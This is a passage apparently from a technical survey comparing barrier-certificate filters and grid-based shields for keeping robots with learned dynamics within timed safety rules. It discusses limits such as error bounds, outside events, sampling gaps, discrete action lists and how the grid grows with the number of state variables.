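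This obstacle looks smaller in discrete time. Mazouz and colleagues' certificate already compares the barrier before and after a jump from one state to the next, so in principle it could also include a jump in the automaton's memory, if it had a value for each pair of cell and automaton state. This extension has yet to be worked out, proved and tested, and their formula would still limit the guarantee to a fixed number of steps.

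A nested timed rule sets new deadlines while the robot is moving. Under the follow-up rule, a robot that enters region a must be in region b between 6 and 7 seconds later. If its top speed is 1 unit per second but only 0.8 can be guaranteed under the learned model, b can be at most 5.6 units away instead of 7. The filter must check this wherever the robot might enter a, and again for any rule that applies when it reaches b. The tree of reachable sets does this calculation for known dynamics. A version for learned dynamics would have to propagate the model's error through every level of the tree.

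Before an outside event happens, the barrier has to keep the robot in a state from which it can respond. In the earlier alarm example, a robot with a top speed of 1 had to stay within 11 units of the point it might have to visit. An error bound of 0.2 reduces this to 9 units. This distance is easy to work out for one alarm, but a second alarm could sound while the robot is answering the first. A shield's game covers every such combination if the model includes it. The barrier methods in the table have no equivalent step that computes the states from which the robot can answer every possible series of events.

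When trips repeat forever, the risk of failure again accumulates from one trip to the next. Ajeleye and Zamani avoid this by sampling on a grid and assuming a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary, so their guarantee has no failure probability to accumulate. But a limit on the total number of visits to a region is a different rule from R5.

Learned shields may also fail to guarantee progress. Anand and colleagues' shields rely on knowing which transitions are possible, but in a learned model the lower bound on the probability of progress may be zero. In the worst case, the robot then never makes progress. Smaller cells and more data can raise that bound, but only if the robot's actions reliably move it out of its current cell.

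### What shields lack in turn

Reed and Lahijanian's shield, like other grid shields, guarantees nothing between samples. The satellite's samples are a minute apart, so its wheels could exceed their speed limit and slow down again between samples without breaking the rule as the shield checks it. A designer can add a safety margin, but choosing it requires a bound on how much the state can change in a minute.

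A finite list of actions suits a satellite that switches between modes, but many robots have continuous inputs. When a learner approaches a wall too fast, a barrier-function filter can reduce its speed by exactly the amount needed, whereas a shield has to use the closest action on its list. A longer list allows smaller corrections but takes more computation. Allowing 20 values for each of two inputs gives 400 actions to check in every cell. In the worst case, the running time of Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm grows with the factorial of the number of actions, although the algorithm ran far faster than that in their experiments.

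The number of state variables is a harder limit. The satellite's 51,450 cells give only about six divisions for each of its six variables. Halving the cell width in every variable would multiply the number of cells by 64, to about 3.3 million, and the number of pairs of cells by 4,096. Barriers with a known formula avoid this growth, as in the simulation of five robots with 15 state variables. When the dynamics are unknown and the inputs are limited, finding a large enough safe set is difficult even without a grid, which is why the hopping robot never hopped.
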